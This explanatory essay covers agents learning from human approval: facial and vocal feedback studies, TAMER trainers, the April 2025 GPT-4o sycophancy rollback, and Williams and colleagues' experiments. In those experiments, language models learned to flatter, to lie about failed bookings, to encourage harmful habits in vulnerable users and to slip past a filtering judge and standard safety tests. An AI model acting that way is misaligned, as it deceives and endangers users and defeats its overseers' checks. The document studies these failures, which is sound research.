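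Other systems reward a robot for pleasing the person it is helping. Li and colleagues describe a robot tutor that Gordon and colleagues tested with 34 preschool children over two months. It calculated a reward from how positive and engaged a child looked, and learned which ways of motivating that child worked. In a chess companion by Leite and colleagues, the reward was the change in a child's mood after the robot had responded with empathy. A better mood is part of the goal for these robots, so their programs don't have to determine whether a smile was feedback on the robot's last action, as a program steering a car through a maze would.

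### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Li and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with one that a program learned from examples. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes, and 498 of them provided usable data. Li, Hung and Whiteson report in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* that 352 of the 561 visitors were children and 209 were adults.

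Everyone gave feedback by pressing keys. Li and colleagues falsely told some visitors that the agent would also learn from their facial expressions, and asked them to look happy or sad as they pressed a key. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their score with those of family or friends training agents in the same room. Using the key presses as labels, the researchers trained a neural network to predict from the two seconds of video around each press whether the feedback was positive or negative. They always tested it on people whose faces were not in the training data.

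| Told to use facial expressions | Leaderboard | Accuracy | Average reward for an action that deserves 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66% | 0.32 |
| Yes | No | 70% | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 73% | 0.46 |
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 0.56 |

(The last column uses the formula for Nico, which assumes equal and random errors. Random guessing would be right about half the time.)

Instructing people to pose made their expressions easier to classify, but having them compete helped more. Competitors' faces moved more in almost every region, while the faces of people who had only received instructions moved more mainly around the mouth. Designers might therefore get clearer signals by making people care about the result than by asking them to act. But the extra expression may partly have been a reaction to the leaderboard. For example, a child might grimace because her brother has overtaken her rather than because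 she disliked the agent's last jump.

These accuracies also come from an easier task than a robot would have. The network classified faces only at moments when someone had pressed a key, so it never had to decide whether a smile was feedback. The researchers also left 31 people out of the facial analysis for reasons such as covering their face, talking or chewing gum. Excluding people who talked is a particular problem for combining facial expressions with spoken praise.

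Agents learned from facial expressions only after the live sessions, when Li and colleagues replayed each recording with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. They paused every 200 steps to test the agent. In the first three groups in the table, the agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with both instructions and a leaderboard, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign of every key press. Both scores were low, since finishing a level was worth 100 points.

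The agents that received only the correct signs show how well agents could learn from a perfect classifier of positive and negative faces. They too fell behind agents trained on the original feedback, which also varied in strength. Performance dropped partway through in all groups, apparently because visitors moved on to behaviours that earned no points, such as picking up mushrooms. Agents with the full feedback recovered, but those with only its sign did not. A program that predicts the strength of approval from a face might do better, though the study did not test this.

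### Observers who are not teaching

Cui and colleagues recorded 17 people, mostly computer science students, watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. They did not ask the observers to teach the taxi, and said only that they were recording reactions for research. The taxi kept switching between looking for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The observers kept the winnings and paid for the losses from a stack of poker chips, so they had a reason to care about how it drove.

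Before relying on a program, six of the researchers tried to interpret the faces themselves. They watched the recordings next to a version of the game that hid what the three types of object were, and ranked the objects from best to worst. Cui and colleagues scored these rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three objects make three pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, and guessing scores 0 on average. The six researchers averaged 0.21. The best averaged 0.57 and was the only one who did significantly better than guessing after a correction for testing six people.

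The program tracked facial muscle and head movements, and estimated the probability that an event had been worth +6, −1 or −5. It then combined the estimates from many events. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three types of object, and the program started by treating them as equally likely. For example, if the taxi hits a roadblock, the program might estimate from the observer's face that the event was worth −5 with a probability of 0.5, −1 with 0.3 and +6 with 0.2. It multiplies the probability of each assignment by the estimate for the reward which that assignment gives to a roadblock, then rescales the results to add up to 1. One estimate like this is almost useless, but after four identical ones, a roadblock is (0.5 / 0.3)⁴, or nearly eight, times as likely to be worth −5 as −1.

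On new recordings of the same 17 people, the program ranked the objects significantly better than guessing. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to choose where to drive. In nine sessions it earned more than it would have by driving at random, and in seven the program ended up favouring reward values that led to the best behaviour. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers ran the live test in homes with their friends, who were unpaid and had less reason to react.

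The taxi had much less to learn than a TAMER agent. It could already plan a route to any object, and only had to choose among six possible sets of rewards.

The recordings also cast doubt on the rule that a smile means approval. Smiles were common but did not correlate strongly with good or bad events. Frowns were more closely related to bad events and nods to good ones, typically starting about a second and a half afterwards. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people smile in frustration as well as delight. Their observers had no reason to make their expressions clear, whereas Arakawa's trainer and many of Li's museum visitors knew, or believed, that a machine was learning from their faces. A fixed rule for smiles may therefore work for posed expressions but fail for spontaneous ones.

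Cui and colleagues also tried to use the observer's face to predict each action's advantage, its Q-value and whether it was optimal. All the models overfitted, learning details of the training recordings that did not carry over to new ones. On new recordings they did no better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspected a timing problem, because the face hardly changes from one step to the next, even if one step is good and the other bad. In this study, faces gave some indication of how people felt about events, but not of which actions they approved of. A robot with only the first kind of information still has to work out which of its actions led to the event.

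### Personal and general models

The program in EMPATHIC used only the face, not information about the game, so it could evaluate a different task. Fourteen of the observers also watched a robot arm sort cans from other objects, in seven attempts of less than 20 seconds each. The researchers simplified the program to estimate how positive a face looked, and averaged its estimates over each attempt and all the observers. The resulting ranking of eight kinds of attempt agreed fairly well with the correct one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). However, averaging over 14 people removes much of the individual variation, and a robot at home may have only one person's face to learn from.

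A model fitted to one person might be more accurate. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Veeriah and colleagues (2016) in which a single well-trained user taught a program to select a grip. The program learned to predict future reward from the user's face, adapted quickly when the user's preferences changed, and reduced the need for explicit feedback. This is encouraging, but a practised user is likely to produce unusually consistent expressions.

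Cui and colleagues expected personal models to outperform general ones but did not test this. The other results do not settle the question either. AIBO's personal models recognised approval and disapproval from tone with 84% accuracy, while Li's general model reached 66% to 78% from faces, but the experiments differed in channel, task and what people knew about the recording. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same people and compare them on the same new recordings. Knierim and colleagues chose an approach in between, using one formula for everyone but measuring each voice against its own baseline.

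A personal model needs labelled examples from its user. AIBO got them from its games, and EMPATHIC's taxi got them from events with known rewards. With either method, the user would not need to label anything but would need to agree to be recorded. Cui and colleagues warn that others could use the same technique without people's consent, for example to infer their beliefs from their reactions to political messages. They also point out that people who know a robot is adapting to their reactions may change those reactions on purpose, and could mislead a robot that others depend on, such as one navigating a busy hospital.

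## Can a learner win praise by influencing its trainer?

A learner can influence its trainer's reactions, which the trainer may also be adjusting to steer it. If the learner is programmed to seek approval, any behavior that produces approval meets its goal, whether or not the task gets done.

Suppose that a cleaning robot learns from its trainer's voice. When it skips the corners of a room, she says "no", which counts as −1. The robot can also lower its head and look sad. When it does this after a scolding, she feels sorry for it and says "it's all right" in a warm tone, which the program scores as 0.5. After several such episodes she scolds it more gently, and her "no" counts as only −0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, skipping the corners and then looking sad is now worth

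−0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.15

If the trainer no longer praises the learner for sweeping the corners, and the program scores silence as 0, then sweeping them is worth 0. A learner that looks ahead will therefore skip the corners to get the comfort that follows the scolding. This loop resembles a positive circuit, except that here the learner's behaviour has changed the size of the rewards. A myopic learner would still sweep the corners, because 0 is better than the −0.3 for skipping them, but it would also learn to look sad after every scolding.

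The robot only needs to be able to choose its expression and to receive the trainer's response to that expression as a reward. It doesn't need to intend to deceive or to know what sadness is.

### Guilt after scolding Kismet

A robot's face can affect the person scolding it. Breazeal and Aryananda report that several people who scolded Kismet had a strong emotional reaction when it looked dejected. They often stopped at once and turned to the experimenter with an anguished expression, saying they felt "terrible" or "guilty". One of the robot's regular caregivers apologised to it throughout her scolding session, explaining that this was only an experiment.

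Kismet's designers had the robot respond to prohibitions with a sad expression so that speakers could see that a scolding had registered. The robot did not learn from people's reactions, so their guilt could not make it look sad more often.

The sessions also don't show that a sad face leads people to comfort the robot. The caregiver soothed Kismet several times after scolding it, but the researchers had asked for both. Looking sad didn't always end the scolding either. When Kismet dipped its head, one newcomer lowered her own head and repeated the reprimand more ominously, and the robot then looked even more dejected. Unlike a trainer at home, she had instructions to continue until she felt she had got the message across.

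### Misbehaving for attention

Kismet's effect on people was a by-product of its design. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues deliberately varied a learner's behaviour to see whether the changes would draw more feedback. Students at the University of Texas at Austin trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval.

A preliminary experiment tested whether the trainer's beliefs mattered by comparing 27 people who knew they were teaching with 30 who thought they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, though the researchers had suspected that people who knew they were teaching would stop once the agent played reasonably well. The two groups' agents also played about equally well. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures, so deceiving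 the trainers had no apparent benefit.

In the main experiment, the agent responded to inattention by playing badly. After each piece, the program updated two running totals:

a = 0.2 × old a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or + 0 if she did not
b = 0.2 × old b + 1

The recent feedback frequency was a / b. It is 1 for a trainer who has responded to every piece for some time. If she misses one piece, it drops to 0.2, and if she responds to the next, it recovers to 0.84. At low frequencies, the agent became more likely to choose a placement worse than the one it rated best, sometimes the worst available.

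Nineteen people trained an ordinary agent that always chose its best-rated placement, and 30 trained one that made bad moves when they gave less feedback. Another 30 trained an agent whose bad moves followed the record of someone in the second group, so they did not depend on how much feedback its own trainer gave. This third group was meant to separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play in response to the trainer.

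Across all the trainers, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. The ordinary agents learned to play significantly better than those in either other group (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024).

Knox and colleagues then looked only at people whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines a game, because a bad move is hard to notice if the agent always plays badly. Among these trainers, those whose agents responded to inattention gave the most feedback, but the difference from the ordinary group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). This analysis kept 16 of the 19 people with ordinary agents and ten of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because excluding one member of a matched pair excluded the other. Anyone who succeeded with a misbehaving agent may already have been unusually diligent. Knox and colleagues compared their result with research showing that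 teachers give more attention to children who misbehave. They claimed to have established the first causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention, but their evidence is too weak to support this.

Even among the successful trainers, extra feedback did not produce better players. Knox and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. Feedback on bad moves may have taught the agent to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, when it needed to tell the best from the second best. Or the misbehaviour may have frustrated people and made their judgements worse. To separate these explanations, they proposed relabelling all the recorded moves with one fixed rule, which would remove any differences in feedback quality. They also warned that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not necessarily do so, and suggested that it might ask for the trainer's attention only when unsure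 what to do.

### Showing the trainer a number

A learner can also influence its trainer by displaying information about itself. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) analysed data from 51 people who trained TAMER agents over the internet, again with key presses, to play Tetris. They could train the agents as often as they liked over seven days. Sixteen saw only the game, 19 also saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, and 16 also saw a chart of the lines it had cleared in each game.

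| Measure | Game only | Uncertainty shown | Performance shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training, relative to game only | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Pieces placed during training, relative to game only | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Key presses, relative to game only | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

The uncertainty chart drew by far the most feedback, but the agents in that group had the lowest average score. Both charts significantly increased the number of key presses on one-tailed tests. The differences in lines cleared were not significant (p = 0.24 for the uncertainty chart and p = 0.27 for the performance chart), so the study gives much stronger evidence that a display can increase feedback than that it can affect learning.

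The way the program calculated uncertainty suggests why the extra feedback might have been poor. It measured how far the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

uncertainty = 0.55 × nearest distance + 0.3 × second distance + 0.15 × third distance

If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. Once the trainer presses a key, the current board counts as the nearest, at a distance of 0, and the uncertainty drops to 0.3 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 6. The bar shrinks by the same amount whether she approves or disapproves, and whether she is right or wrong, so a trainer who wants to lower the agent's uncertainty can press either key.

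Li and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the feedback recorded from trainers who had seen only the game. Wherever a trainer had given no feedback, they added random approval or disapproval with a set probability. At a probability of 0.25, the resulting agents had about the same final score and average uncertainty as those trained with the uncertainty chart. People could therefore have been pressing keys just to shrink the bar, though the simulation cannot show that they were. The match was weaker for uncertainty over time, where a probability of 0.5 fitted better after the first 400 pieces.

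Among trainers who saw the uncertainty chart, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to train agents that played worse (a correlation of −0.73, p = 0.004). This would make sense if they were responding to the agent's apparent need for help. But this was one of 24 correlations the researchers tested, so the result needs to be replicated. The researchers drew a comparison with management, where the saying "you get what you measure" describes employees who improve whatever figure their employer tracks.

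Telling trainers how their agent ranks against other people's can also greatly affect their engagement, according to earlier research cited by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*.

In all these experiments, the designers decided how the learner would influence people. The evidence of learners discovering ways to do this through their own training comes from language models.

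### From live scores to comparisons

Much of the way language models are trained from human approval comes from a method that replaced live scores with comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people compare two stretches of a learner's behaviour and choose the one they preferred. The program fitted a reward function to these choices and then trained the learner to maximise it. Pref-GUIDE later fitted a reward function to recordings of live scores.

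Researchers asked for comparisons for practical reasons. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), many tasks are hard for people to demonstrate or score, and asking them which behaviour they prefer is more natural. Comparisons also take much less of their time. Feedback on as little as 1% of the learner's actions could be enough, partly because the program chose the pairs on which several versions of its reward model differed most. The people comparing behaviour did not have to understand the algorithm, whereas Knox and Stone's trainers needed instructions and practice.

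Having a trainer compare recordings of a cleaning robot afterwards removes one way the robot could manipulate her. She is not scolding it at the time, so its sad face cannot make her stop. She may still prefer the recording in which the robot looks sorry. The reward fitted to her choices would then include a bonus for looking sorry, because it predicts what people prefer rather than whether the floor is clean.

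Developers usually train language models on the judgements of paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing interest in using feedback from ordinary users instead, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. This feedback costs the company nothing and rewards the model for pleasing the company's customers. It also brings back live scoring by the person the system is talking to.

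### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

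OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.2 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9.

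| Weight of primary signal / clicks | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Nobody has changed either opinion of the two answers, but training now favours flattery.

OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and the company's early assessment was that each change may have contributed.

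OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial had liked it. Such trials measure clicks, preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a trial that counts their clicks will have the same bias as a training signal based on clicks.

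### Learning whom to flatter

OpenAI's account describes a product in which many things changed at once, whereas Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of user feedback in an experiment. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it to produce more of the responses that earned a thumbs-up and fewer of those that earned a thumbs-down. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and supplied most of their feedback, though GPT-4o-mini supplied it for one of the four kinds of conversation.

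| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
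| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking case shows the difference between approval and success most clearly, because the user cannot see that the tool has failed and gives a false confirmation the same thumbs-up as a real ticket.

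At first, every simulated user rewarded this kind of behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered that unrealistic for the conversations about harmful habits, so they reduced the share of such users, in one case to 2%. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by the background information it received about each user, even when that information did not describe the vulnerable ones as gullible.

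Average approval can make this problem look like a small improvement. Suppose 98% of users approve of good advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that advises everyone well gets 98% approval, while one that encourages the vulnerable 2% and advises everyone else well gets 100%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the problem. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored about the same on these tests as it had before.

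When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They cautioned that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argued that recruiting real people would be costly and, for conversations like these, possibly unethical. They cited a study by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators and found that training on human approval can lead models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

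Williams and colleagues compare their findings with recommender systems, which can also learn to influence people in order to please them. Neither they nor OpenAI compare their findings with robot training. One could draw a parallel with Kismet or TAMER because those systems can also affect the person who rewards them. But a TAMER trainer is trying to teach a task, whereas someone who clicks a thumbs-up may only mean that she enjoyed the answer. Both studies also concern real or simulated clicks, not tone of voice or facial expressions. A system rewarded for a pleased voice would have the same incentive to influence people, and people control their voices less deliberately than their clicks.

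### Delay, outside judges and outcomes

One possible remedy is to ask for a judgement later. A traveller who rates the booking assistant after reaching the airport will not approve of a booking that was never made. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI was explaining what went wrong, though, and the statement does not report a test of delayed ratings. Delay also makes credit assignment harder and gives a system more time to influence the person before she judges it. Williams and colleagues expected better methods for training over long conversations to make manipulation more effective. Their own attempts with up to ten turns did not significantly increase manipulation, but the training was unstable.

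Another remedy is to have someone other than the user judge the model's answers. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share. Williams and colleagues give this as one reason paid annotators should be harder to manipulate than users, but Wen and colleagues' results show that annotators can still be manipulated.

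Williams and colleagues tested an automated outside judge. A second language model read each conversation and removed those it classified as harmful from the training data, whatever the user had clicked. This often reduced the harmful behaviour. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about their trip, which the judge was less likely to detect. In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the judge had not removed.

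Adding ordinary safety examples helped even less. The model still encouraged harmful habits when these examples made up as much as 75% of its training data. But it did better on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. Expert testers had doubts about the update, which supports giving such judgements more weight, though one episode cannot show how often they would be right.

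A designer can also measure the outcome. A program can check whether a ticket exists or how many lines a Tetris player has cleared, and feeling sorry for the learner doesn't change either result. Li and colleagues showed trainers such a measure in a performance chart, and the agents in that group had the highest average score, although the difference could be due to chance. Outcomes are much harder to measure when someone turns to a system for comfort or advice, because feeling better is part of what the person wants and whether the advice was good may not become clear for months.
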